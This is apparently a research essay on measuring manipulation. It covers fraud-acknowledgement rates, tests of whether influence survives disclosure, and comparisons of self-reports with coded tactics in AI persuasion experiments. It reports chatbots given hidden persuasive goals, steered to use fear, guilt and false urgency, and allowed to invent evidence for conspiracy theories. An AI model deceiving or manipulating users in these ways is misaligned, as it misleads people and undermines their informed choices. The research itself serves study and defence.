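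In the Consumer Fraud Research Group's study, investment fraud victims answered 58% of financial questions correctly, compared with 41% for people who weren't victims. But in a later survey of 125 investment fraud victims and 258 other people, Shadel and Pak found that victims were worse at identifying the lines that con artists use. The victims took this test after losing their money, so they had apparently not learned to recognise the sales pitch from the experience.

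Romance scams should also be hard for victims to acknowledge, because they have to accept that the relationship was false as well as that the money is gone. When AARP recontacted victims, romance scams were among the five most common types for people who did not acknowledge a loss, but not for those who did. The same was true of scams selling pain relief, where a customer who feels better may think the product worked. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, 66% of romance-scam victims called it fraud, compared with 84% of people deceived about a family member, who can discover the lie by calling the real relative. This difference would fit some romance-scam victims still believing the scammer, but each percentage is based on ten or fewer cases.

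A better survey could separate the explanations by asking in stages. Researchers would first name the company and ask whether the person had sent it money, with some people answering privately and others to an interviewer. If more people admitted the payment in private, embarrassment or distrust of the interviewer would be a likely reason. Researchers could then show a record of the payment and ask what the person thinks happened to the money. Shadel and Pak suggest letting people tick several reasons for a loss, including a falling market and having been misled, so that they can admit the fraud without taking all the blame. Finally, researchers could show the court's findings and ask whether the person accepts them. Someone who remembers paying, speaks openly about it and still rejects the findings probably still believes in the offer.

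### Correcting a prevalence estimate

If some victims say no and nobody falsely says yes, then

true rate = reported rate ÷ acknowledgement rate

In an international crime survey from 2000, an average of 7.7% of people across 20 countries said they had been a victim of consumer fraud in the past year. Shadel and Pak double this figure to just over 15% because they assume that half of victims acknowledge the fraud, and their estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

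| Acknowledgement rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 56% (victims under 55 in the AARP Foundation study) | 13.8% |
| 50% (lottery victims, 2003) | 15.4% |
| 37% (victims over 55 in the AARP Foundation study) | 20.8% |
| 27% (investment victims, 2003) | 28.5% |
| 20% (investment victims asked about "consumer fraud") | 38.5% |

None of these rates clearly applies to the survey, which asked people whether a seller had cheated them on the quantity, quality or price of something. Admitting that a shop overcharged you is much less embarrassing than admitting you paid to collect a prize that didn't exist, so even doubling the survey's figure may be too much.

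False reports can matter just as much. If F is the share of non-victims who say yes, the correction becomes

true rate = (reported rate − F) ÷ (acknowledgement rate − F)

If 7.7% of respondents report fraud and half of victims acknowledge it, the true rate is 11.9% when 2% of non-victims also report fraud (F = 2%), and 6.0% when 5% do. In the second case, the survey overstates fraud even though half of the victims do not report it.

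If victims in one group acknowledge fraud less often than victims in another, a survey can also wrongly show which group is defrauded more. Suppose that 10% of people under 55 and 8% of people over 55 report fraud. If victims in each group acknowledged fraud at the rates the AARP Foundation found, the true figures would be 17.9% and 21.6%, so the older group would be worse affected. Surveys by the US Federal Trade Commission found the lowest rates of fraud among people aged 65 and over (DeLiema, 2018). Older victims' reluctance to acknowledge fraud may partly explain this, though those surveys asked about specific experiences and would need their own correction.

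An acknowledgement rate should be used to correct a survey's fraud estimate only if it was measured with the same questions. Morgan (2021), in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, reports that 1.25% of adults had experienced fraud in the past year, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics survey. Dividing this figure by the share who called their experience fraud would be wrong, because the 1.25% already includes people who didn't. The survey may have missed other victims, but finding out how many would require asking people with verified losses its screening questions.

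Surveys of known fraud victims can overstate or understate how often victims acknowledge being defrauded. Some victims may be on the lists used for these surveys because they complained, which would overstate acknowledgement. About half of the investment victims and 59% of the lottery victims refused to take part in the Consumer Fraud Research Group's survey, and they may have been more ashamed than those who agreed, which would also overstate it. Acknowledgement would be understated if some people were listed by mistake or were defrauded before the period a question covers.

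### What fraud can tell us about manipulation

A fraud victim has usually heard a false statement and lost money, and the police may have told them they were defrauded. Someone manipulated by a chatbot may have none of this evidence. If the chatbot left out an important fact, they may never have a reason to be suspicious. This suggests that people would acknowledge manipulation even less often than fraud, but they may also have less reason to be ashamed of it.

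Acknowledging fraud is also different from acknowledging manipulation. The Consumer Fraud Research Group coded 128 secretly recorded sales calls by con artists and found an average of 8.6 influence tactics in each, such as making an offer seem scarce. The group notes that legitimate businesses use most of the same tactics, and that home shopping programmes combine many of them. An investor who says "it was a fraud" may mean only that the investment didn't exist, and may not know which tactics persuaded them. A viewer who buys a real bracelet because of a countdown clock has no fraud to report, even if the clock manipulated them.

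There is no police list of people whom a chatbot has manipulated, so researchers have no comparable group to interview. Controlled experiments can estimate how many people a tactic influenced, but not which ones, so researchers can't use them to calculate an acknowledgement rate in the same way.

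## Whether influence survives disclosure of its tactics

A phone scam about a fake lottery works only while the victim believes the lottery exists. This suggests a way to recognise manipulation without relying on anyone to notice it. Researchers can tell people beforehand how someone is going to influence them, then see whether the influence still works. This is one form of the publicity test, but philosophers have usually meant other forms, which can give different results for the same case.

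### From Kant to nudges

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the person doing it couldn't announce its guiding principle without defeating their own purpose or making everyone resist. His main example was rebellion, since subjects who openly reserved a right to overthrow their ruler would defeat their own purpose. He also noted that passing the test doesn't make an action just, because someone with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide their plans.

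In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls required principles of justice to be public, meaning that people should be able to know and accept the principles that govern their society, knowing that others do too. Sissela Bok applied the idea to deception in *Lying* (1978), asking whether a liar's excuse would satisfy reasonable people, including people who take the side of the person deceived. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein borrowed the principle from Rawls and held that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. They thought subliminal advertising would fail this test even in a good cause.

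*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens's observation that default options "typically work best in the dark." It also describes a 2011 House of Lords report, which said that how covert a nudge is should be a main criterion for judging it. The report preferred direct disclosure on ethical grounds but settled for nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because telling everyone about a nudge might make it less effective.

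There are at least three disclosure tests. Thaler and Sunstein ask whether the influencer would be willing to disclose the influence. Bovens's remark, like Kant's point about rebels, is about whether the influence would still work once disclosed. Bok asks whether the people affected could accept the influence.

A surprise party fails the second test, but most guests of honour would happily accept having been misled. A mugger is willing to disclose what he is doing, and his threat works because the victim knows about it, but the victim doesn't accept it. A shop that admits in its terms and conditions to using countdown clocks has shown it is willing to disclose them, even if no customer reads the admission.

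Persuadees are the obvious people to ask about the third test, but an experiment can settle the second better than they can.

### Measuring what survives

The second test is often put as a yes-or-no question, but disclosure can remove part of an effect. It is more useful to calculate a surviving share:

surviving share = effect with disclosure ÷ effect without disclosure

A share of 1 means disclosure made no difference, and a share of 0 means it removed the effect. The share can be negative if people who know about the influence move the other way.

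Both effects should be measured against a control group, because before-and-after changes can distort the share. Suppose support rises by 12 points without disclosure and 6 with it, and 3 points of each rise come from answering the questions twice. The apparent share is 6/12, or 0.5, but the true share is 3/9, or 0.33.

Like the share that remains after a debriefing, it is a group average, so it can't identify who resisted.

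### Disclosing a chatbot's instructions

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their British experiment the week before this requirement took effect, partly to test whether this kind of disclosure reduces persuasion.

One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge before the chat, and a banner with the same information throughout. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, and a banner saying that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion."

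The AI label had no measurable effect. Support rose by 13.1 points among people who saw the label and 12.6 among people who didn't, and the 90% confidence interval for the adjusted difference runs from about −2 to +2 points. Of the people shown the label, 97.8% recalled it, so they hadn't overlooked it. But nearly everyone knew they were talking to an AI anyway, and 29.5% of people with no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

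Disclosing the instructions cut the rise from 12.6 points to 6.3, a surviving share of 0.50. The preregistered model, which adjusts for people's earlier opinions, estimates a reduction of 6.77 points, which gives a share of 0.46. If we treat the 12.6 points as exact, the confidence interval for the reduction implies a share between 0.27 and 0.65. The estimated effect of disclosure was negative for all 60 policy issues.

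Only 79.1% of people who saw the longer card recalled what it had disclosed. If the card affected only those people, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points. If they would otherwise have shifted 13.1 points, like the group with the AI label, about 35% of their shift survived the disclosure. This estimate is exploratory, and the card might well have made some people more careful even if they later forgot what it said.

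Disclosure also changed how people judged the conversation. Manipulation ratings rose by 0.62 points, and people who saw the instructions rated the chatbot 5 points colder out of 100 than those who saw only the AI label. Ratings of feeling deceived rose less, from 1.74 to 2.02 out of 7, which makes sense because people who know about a hidden goal are no longer deceived about it. Among people who saw the instructions, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once during the chat, about twice the share in either other group.

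The researchers don't know which part of the disclosure mattered, because the card presented the goal, the method and the concealment together. They also selected issues on which an earlier chatbot had been unusually persuasive, and required everyone to chat for at least two rounds. Outside an experiment, some people would close the window after reading such a card, so the total effect of a campaign could fall further. But people might learn to ignore the card after seeing it often.

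### A general warning

Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a preprint from September 2026, tested warnings that disclosed less. Its general warning said that language models can make honest mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. It didn't say that the chatbot in the study would do so.

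In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either factual or emotional appeals. Participants stated their opinions and chose which of two organisations on opposite sides of the issue should receive $100. The general warning reduced the combined score by 1.81 points out of 100. In the second study, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some saw only the general warning, and others were also told which side the chatbot had been instructed to argue for.

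| Warning in the second study | Effect on attitude change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General | −3.23 points | −6.51 to 0.04 |
| General plus the chatbot's goal | −3.50 points | −6.93 to −0.06 |

The two warnings did about equally well (p = 0.86 for the difference). But each interval is more than six points wide, so naming the goal could have made a modest difference that the study did not detect.

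Across both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1%, with a confidence interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. The surviving share is therefore 0.52, close to the British result. But the figure depends on how they combine the results. They averaged percentage reductions because persuasion varied greatly between topics. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, they got 2.06 points, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.42 points. Dividing one by the other gives a reduction of about a quarter. This isn't a proper estimate, because the two averages weight the studies differently and the second is very imprecise, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the figure of one half.

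The size of the original effect is uncertain too. The chatbot argued against people's opinions unless those opinions started near the middle, so some of the movement in every group was probably regression to the mean, and the true surviving share may be lower than 0.52. Regression to the mean doesn't affect the comparison in points between people who saw a warning and people who didn't, because people were randomly assigned to see one or not.

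A general warning worked when the British AI label didn't, most likely because the warning mentioned a motive. People already knew they were talking to an AI, but many may not have considered that somebody could have told it to take a side. But the writing-assistant experiments showed that warning people a chatbot might be biased isn't always enough.

### Older experiments on forewarning

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined the results of experiments in which researchers warned people that they were about to receive a message against their views. Some warnings mentioned an intent to persuade, while others gave the message's topic and position.

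Across 17 studies, people who received a warning agreed with the message afterwards less than people who didn't, by an average of 0.38 standard deviations. In seven studies, people who received both the warning and the message still agreed with it 0.21 standard deviations more than people who received neither. Adding these figures implies that the message would have moved people by about 0.59 standard deviations without a warning, so about 36% of its effect (0.21/0.59) remained after one. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from different sets of studies. With only seven studies, it also isn't certain that a similar set of experiments would find any remaining effect.

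As in the recent American experiments, the amount of detail in a warning made little difference. Warnings that mentioned only an intent to persuade reduced agreement by 0.45 standard deviations, and those that gave the topic and position without mentioning intent reduced it by 0.42.

Whether people cared about the subject mattered much more. In several experiments, researchers told students that a proposed university policy, such as compulsory final examinations, would start either soon or years later. Across six experiments that varied people's stake in this or a similar way, a warning reduced agreement by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic was important to them and by 0.01 when it wasn't. Warnings also had no clear effect when researchers distracted people between the warning and the message. Wood and Quinn conclude that people resist by thinking of arguments for their own side, which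 requires some motivation and a chance to think.

The share of influence that survives a warning is hard to use for classifying tactics because it can vary with the audience and the situation. With the same message and warning, the share could be near 1 for people who don't care about the topic and near 0 for people who do. A salesperson could also raise the share by keeping the customer busy.

Warnings often had the opposite effect before the message arrived. In 20 studies, people who expected a message had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards its position. They moved furthest when the speaker was an expert, and the shift disappeared if the researchers cancelled the message. Wood and Quinn think people agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. Someone who has done this could honestly say afterwards that the message didn't change their mind. Researchers who disclose an influence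 should therefore record people's opinions before the disclosure as well as after the message.

### Defaults that keep working

Warnings seem to be less effective against defaults, the options that take effect if people do nothing. Loewenstein and colleagues asked alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what medical care they would want near the end of life. Some people received a form with answers already ticked in favour of prolonging life with treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes, and others received one ticked in favour of comfort. Participants learned about the defaults either before or after they filled in the form. Then everyone filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

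The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over five treatments.

| When they answered | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet told | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |
| Second form, told before the first | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 points |

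Telling people about the default beforehand reduced the gap from 16.7 points to 9.5, so 57% of the effect survived. The disclosure also told them that other participants had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to take the ticked answers as medical advice. A hospital that disclosed its default would normally still be recommending it, so more of the effect might survive.

The second form is closer to a debriefing. People who had learned about the default only after the first form could now change their answers with very little effort, but two-thirds of the original gap remained. Some may have come to agree with their original answers, and others may have seen no reason to reconsider dialysis.

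Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, told people how the default was likely to affect them. In one experiment, 363 students imagined joining a social network and decided which personal information to share. In another, 429 online workers chose how many extra surveys to complete for real money. Defaults influenced choices in both experiments, and disclosure didn't significantly change the size of the effect.

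The researchers also offered free hot chocolate to passers-by at a university. Without disclosure, 100% took whipped cream when it was the default and 6% when it wasn't. With a sign explaining the default's intended effect, the figures were 90% and 2%. The gap fell from 94 points to 88, so the share of the effect that survived disclosure was 0.94. Bruns and colleagues (2018) likewise found that a default donation to climate protection still worked when they disclosed it.

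Steffel and colleagues think disclosure fails because people don't know how to correct for a default. People who see a ticked box first think of reasons to leave it ticked, and these reasons carry more weight than later ones. Knowing that the box is meant to influence them doesn't change this order. It helped to ask people to say which option they preferred and why, as they would have to if neither box were ticked.

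Disclosure also improved people's opinion of whoever had set the default. According to The Conversation, this was true even when that person's motives were selfish. A company could therefore disclose a self-serving default, keep nearly all of its effect and earn some goodwill.

### Errors in both directions

The evidence doesn't fit the idea that manipulation needs to be hidden. If that idea were right, disclosing the tactics would remove most of the effect of manipulative influence but little of the effect of legitimate influence.

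| Influence | Without disclosure | With disclosure | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| British chatbot arguing from facts | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | 0.50 |
| American political chatbots | – | 48.1% less | 0.52 |
| Persuasive messages before 2000 | about 0.59 SD | 0.21 SD | 0.36 |
| Defaults for end-of-life care | 16.7 points | 9.5 points | 0.57 |
| Default whipped cream | 94 points | 88 points | 0.94 |

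The chatbot in the first row used mostly accurate facts, yet lost about half of its effect after disclosure. The default in the fourth row gave people no reasons and lost slightly less. Loewenstein and colleagues present 0.57 as evidence that defaults survive transparency, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr present 0.50 as a large reduction in persuasion. Both descriptions are fair, but any cut-off between the two values would be arbitrary, and sampling error could easily reverse their order.

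Commercial chatbots can also keep most of their effect after disclosure. With a warning and labels, the Princeton shopping chatbot kept about 86% of its effect, measured above the rate expected by chance. Few people would conclude that its hard selling was more legitimate than a factual argument about policy.

One reply is that the British chatbot deserved to lose some influence. A true fact is weaker evidence when it comes from someone who would have told you only the facts on one side. Suppose that there are ten studies of a policy, and that each has a 70% chance of being favourable if the policy works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. Someone who starts out undecided hears about one favourable study. If a neutral source picked it at random, the evidence favours the policy by 0.7 to 0.3, and the listener should become 70% confident. An advocate, however, will mention a favourable study whenever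 at least one exists. The chance of that is

1 − 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 1.00 if the policy works

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97 if it doesn't

so the listener should be only about 51% confident. If this listener took the advocate for a neutral source, most of the change in their opinion would depend on that mistake. On this view, the 6.3 points that disappeared in the British experiment may be roughly the part of the effect that relied on people not knowing the chatbot had taken a side. The low share would then be a correct result, and the concealment would be manipulative even though the facts were true.

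But people can also resist too much. After the message about partisan bias in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the surviving share for the chatbot's economic corrections was 0.72. Rejecting a good argument because of who is making it is also a mistake, and the surviving share doesn't show whether listeners did that or discounted a one-sided case by the right amount.

The reply doesn't help with high shares either. An effect might survive disclosure because people see nothing wrong with it. Someone who likes hot chocolate with or without whipped cream may sensibly take whichever is offered. An effect might also survive because people can't resist it even when they try, which is how Steffel and colleagues explain why defaults still work after disclosure. In the second case, survival is a reason for more concern, as the European Commission's guidelines recognise.

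The British chatbot would get different results on the other two tests. It was instructed to hide its goal, so a real campaign using it would not have been willing to disclose what it was doing during the chat. Yet people who saw those instructions did not, on average, find the campaign unacceptable. On the 7-point acceptability scale, the researchers' model gives 4.46 for a person with neutral views on the policy who had read the card and 4.85 for a similar person who had seen nothing, both on the accepting side of the midpoint. A minority could still have objected strongly, and a campaign shouldn't assume that the average reflects their views.

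### Exposing a tactic or spreading distrust

A disclosure can work by exposing a particular trick or by making people trust everything less. Both reduce persuasion by a manipulative chatbot, but general distrust also reduces persuasion by an honest one.

Orchinik and Rand measured trust in generative AI before and after the conversation, and found that warnings lowered it by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. They take this as a sign that the protection was specific to political persuasion. The result is mildly reassuring, but people can keep trusting AI in general while dismissing sound arguments from the chatbot they are talking to.

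Their first study came closer to an answer because it randomly varied both whether the chatbot relied on facts or emotions and whether people saw the warning. If the warning mainly helped people see through emotional appeals, it should have worked better against those. But its percentage effect did not vary significantly across the strategies and topics they tested. The warning seems more likely to have made people generally cautious than to have helped them detect a tactic. However, emotional appeals can be fair and factual ones misleading, so the study didn't compare manipulative persuaders with honest ones.

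A better experiment would include one chatbot that gives accurate arguments and mentions the main points against its position, and another that invents statistics and deadlines in support of the same position. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of the chatbots, with or without an accurate description of how it works, and a control group would talk about something else. The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers for how far each chatbot shifts people's views compared with the control group.

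| | No disclosure | Disclosure exposes the tactic | Disclosure spreads distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest chatbot | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Manipulative chatbot | 14 | 4 | 7 |

If disclosure exposes the tactic, the share of influence that survives is 0.90 for the honest chatbot and 0.29 for the manipulative one. If disclosure causes general distrust, the share is 0.50 for both. An experiment with only the manipulative chatbot would find a large reduction in influence in either case.

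Researchers should decide beforehand to compare the share of its effect that each chatbot loses, because losses in points can mislead. In the last column, both chatbots lose half of their effect, but the manipulative one loses 7 points and the honest one 5, which might look like discernment.

The two chatbots would need different descriptions, and an alarming description might reduce persuasion whatever it disclosed. Another group should therefore see a general warning, worded identically for both chatbots. To measure how much influence an accusation can remove by itself, researchers could also tell some people, falsely, that the honest chatbot invents its statistics, and correct this afterwards. This matters in practice because, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, a disclosure is only as reliable as the company or campaign that provides it, so they want disclosures to be binding and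 open to audit.

Everyone in this experiment should also rate how manipulative their chatbot was. If accurate disclosure raised ratings for the manipulative chatbot but did not change them for the honest one, participants' ratings would be much more informative after disclosure than before it.

### Asking people what they would have done

An easier approach is to debrief people who saw no disclosure and ask whether the influence would have worked had they known about the tactics. They have to imagine a conversation they never had, and many will probably say no, either to save face or because it seems obvious, once they know the tactics, that they would have resisted.

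Researchers could check these answers against an experiment. In the British study, they could have shown the card to people in the undisclosed group after the chat, then asked what their final rating would have been if they had read it before the chat. If people judged this accurately, their answers would average about 6 points above their starting ratings. If they said their ratings wouldn't have changed at all, they would be overestimating how well reading the card would have protected them.

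## Self-reports compared with coders, attitude change and accuracy

Researchers can also check persuadees' reports by coding the conversations, measuring attitude change and checking the facts. Few studies of AI persuaders do all of this, but several use two or three of these measures, and the results often diverge.

### Coded tactics and changes of mind

In Google DeepMind's trials, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. Two-thirds of them discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. Akbulut and colleagues told the chatbot to use particular manipulative tactics on half of these people. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The remaining third read cards with one-sided arguments.

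A language model checked the chatbot's replies about policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was steered to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a goal.

The next table covers people who started out on the other side from the chatbot or the cards, and shows how many changed sides.

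| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with only a goal | Chatbot steered to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy, the steered chatbot used tactics in more than three times as many replies as the other chatbot, but the two did not differ significantly in how many people they won over. The same was true of finance, although there the steered chatbot was better at strengthening views people already held. Steering clearly led more people to change sides only on health. The cards were persuasive too, so comparing the chatbot with them shows only what it added, not the whole effect of the arguments.

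People were less likely to change their minds when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on their sources of information or maligned a group. Appeals to fear may backfire, or the chatbot may have used them on people who were already resisting. Randomly assigning individual tactics would better distinguish these explanations. The researchers revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and they did not correct for testing many correlations at once.

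Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, compared coded tactics with changes in individuals' beliefs. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In two-thirds of the conversations, the chatbot had a hidden incentive that was either harmful, such as making the user emotionally dependent on it, or prosocial, such as encouraging the user to seek support offline. Beliefs moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the harmful incentives and hardly at all towards the prosocial ones, perhaps because people already agreed with those.

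The researchers then scored every conversation with automated detectors from earlier work for traits such as deception and mental manipulation. They correlated nine scores with how far each person's belief had moved in either direction. Eight of the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was 0.14.

Shen and colleagues conclude that detecting manipulation is a different task from predicting belief change. That is right, but even a perfect detector would have done badly on this test. Beliefs shifted by an average of 5.8 points with a hidden incentive and 1.4 without one, while the standard deviation was about 22 in both cases. The difference between the groups is therefore only 0.20 standard deviations (d). If p is the share of conversations with a hidden incentive, a detector that identified all of them correctly would have a correlation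 with belief change of

r = d / √(d² + 1 / (p(1 − p))) = 0.20 / √(0.04 + 4.5) ≈ 0.09

It would be lower still for the measure the researchers used, the size of the change regardless of direction. The low correlations therefore don't show that the detectors were wrong about which conversations were manipulative.

Language models did better when the researchers gave them the transcript and the person's starting belief and asked them to predict the final belief. Predicted and actual change correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. Some of this accuracy may come from the starting belief alone, because a person who starts at 95 out of 100 has far more room to move down than up.

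Labelling tactics during a chat protected people in Smith and colleagues' experiment, so a detector may be useful even if it can't predict belief change.

### Persuadees' ratings of a chatbot told to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants eight questions about the chatbot, none of them about manipulation. The closest were whether it gave them a "balanced and objective perspective" and whether its "main priority was helping me make the best decision for myself". Both chatbots had a hidden goal, so a fully informed person should have disagreed with both. The averages below are out of 5.

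| Topic | Balanced: only a goal | Balanced: steered | Prioritised me: only a goal | Prioritised me: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 3.70 | 3.50 | 3.64 | 3.50 |
| Finance | 3.56 | 3.47 | 3.80 | 3.82 |
| Health | 2.48 | 2.64 | 2.73 | 2.99 |

On policy, people rated the steered chatbot lower on both items. With nearly 1,200 people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Ratings of how knowledgeable, helpful and enjoyable the chatbot was barely differed between groups, so people seem to have noticed something specific about its fairness.

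But they didn't notice much. The difference in balance is about 0.16 standard deviations. We can put the coded tactics on a roughly similar scale by converting the two rates with the normal curve, as in signal detection theory:

z(0.303) − z(0.088) = −0.52 − (−1.35) ≈ 0.84

This comparison is loose because one figure describes replies and the other people's impressions of whole conversations. Still, the instruction to manipulate affected the coding results much more than what people reported.

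On health, by contrast, people rated the steered chatbot as more balanced and more concerned with helping them, and it also changed more people's minds. The ratings probably favoured it because the other version was dull. People found that version more repetitive (4.25 against 3.98) and less knowledgeable (2.78 against 3.32), and a poor general impression may have made their answers to every question less favourable. A developer who used these ratings to choose between the two versions would have picked the one instructed to manipulate.

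### Ratings of chatbots that make false claims

People's ratings can also favour the less accurate of two chatbots. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot that argued for or against it. A fact-checking model classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so people who came to believe their theory more had almost always become less accurate. The study is unusual in measuring the accuracy of both people's beliefs and what the chatbot told them.

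The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The two changes did not differ significantly in size.

| | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its claims that were false | 26.5% | 11.8% |
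| Strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Adversarial (−2) to collaborative (2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Unbiased (−2) to biased (2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Rise in trust in AI (7-point scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The chatbot that misled people got better ratings for its arguments, its information and its manner, and people trusted AI more afterward. A second experiment with ordinary GPT-4o had similar results, though the difference in trust was not clearly significant. In one sentence pooling all four experiments, the paper reports that people preferred the chatbot arguing against conspiracies. This conflicts with the results of the individual experiments and with the paper's discussion, so it may be a mistake.

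Costello and colleagues suggest that evidence for a conspiracy seems more informative because it is surprising, and that people had picked theories they found partly believable, so the chatbot arguing against the theory had to challenge their views. Agreement probably mattered too, as it does for sycophantic chatbots. People's belief started at about 55, so those who heard the case for the theory ended about 32 points from full agreement with their chatbot, and those who heard the case against it ended about 43 points away.

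Of these ratings, the bias rating is the closest to a rating of manipulation, and it did not differ between the two chatbots. Participants weren't necessarily wrong, because both chatbots argued for only one side, and someone who takes "biased" to mean "one-sided" should rate them the same. But no one could have told from this rating that one chatbot made false claims more than twice as often as the other.

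After giving their ratings, people who had heard the case for a conspiracy were told that the chatbot might have lied to them, then talked with a second chatbot that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a correcting conversation, which left the effect of the first one intact. Fact-checking therefore distinguished the two kinds of influence, which people's ratings had not done, although GPT-4o, which did the correcting, might argue against most conspiracy theories anyway. It would be useful to ask people to rate the first chatbot again after the correction.

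### Persuasion and the accuracy of claims

If people can't check facts during a conversation, false claims might persuade them just as well as true ones. According to Akbulut and colleagues, a 2025 study of political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and others found that chatbots persuade mainly by including many facts in their replies. Costello and colleagues argue that claims that only look factual are enough to persuade people.

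Their third experiment tested this by telling ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for conspiracies, the share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its effect on belief fell partly because the chatbot failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. Where it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. The instruction made little difference to how well it argued against conspiracies.

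So false claims seem to have helped, but persuaders that make more of them aren't always more persuasive. The fourth experiment used four leading models of the time and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model arguing for the theory | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

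GPT-5.2 usually disobeyed its instructions and argued against the theory. Among the other three models, the one that made the fewest false claims changed beliefs the most, though these models differ in many other ways.

Accurate claims could also leave people with less accurate beliefs. In the first three experiments, belief in the conspiracy rose by an average of 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points even in the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims. A chatbot can mislead people with accurate claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

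In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Grok or Gemini argued for it, that proportion rose by 4 to 9 points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful about what they say publicly. If so, some people may have had doubts about their new belief that didn't show up in their belief ratings or their opinions of the chatbot.

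### How far coders agree with one another

When persuadees and coders disagree, it is tempting to assume that the coders are right, but coders often disagree among themselves. Researchers commonly measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Akbulut and colleagues compared their language model with human coders. On clear examples of the eight tactics, it matched the experts' labels about 95% of the time. On a harder set of replies, it matched the labels of people without special training only 57% of the time. Experts also coded a small number of these harder replies. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.15 with the language model and −0.05 with the untrained coders, which is slightly worse than chance.

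These figures probably understate how well coders would agree about ordinary conversations. The harder set consisted of replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged, so it had no obviously innocent ones. Alpha can also be low when nearly every answer is the same. If two coders each mark 90% of replies as manipulative at random, they will agree 82% of the time, but alpha will be about 0.

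Coders agree more about whether a chatbot is trying to persuade at all. Costello and colleagues used an automated judge for this question, and it matched human coders 84% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, a similar scale that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66. Human coders agreed with each other about as well.

The disagreement between experts and untrained coders matters for studies of persuadees, because most persuadees are untrained too. If an expert calls a conversation manipulative and the persuadee doesn't, the persuadee may have missed something because they were the target, or may use the word differently. Researchers could separate these explanations by having other untrained people read the transcript. If those readers agree with the expert, being the target probably explains the disagreement.

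### Which studies took which measures

The table covers five studies of AI persuaders.

| Study | Asked persuadees about manipulation | Coded the chatbot's tactics | Measured change | Checked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | No, but asked about balance | Yes, for policy | Beliefs and actions | No |
| Costello and colleagues | No, but asked about bias | Only whether it tried to persuade | Beliefs and planned posts | Claims and beliefs |
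| Shen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with automated detectors | Beliefs | No |
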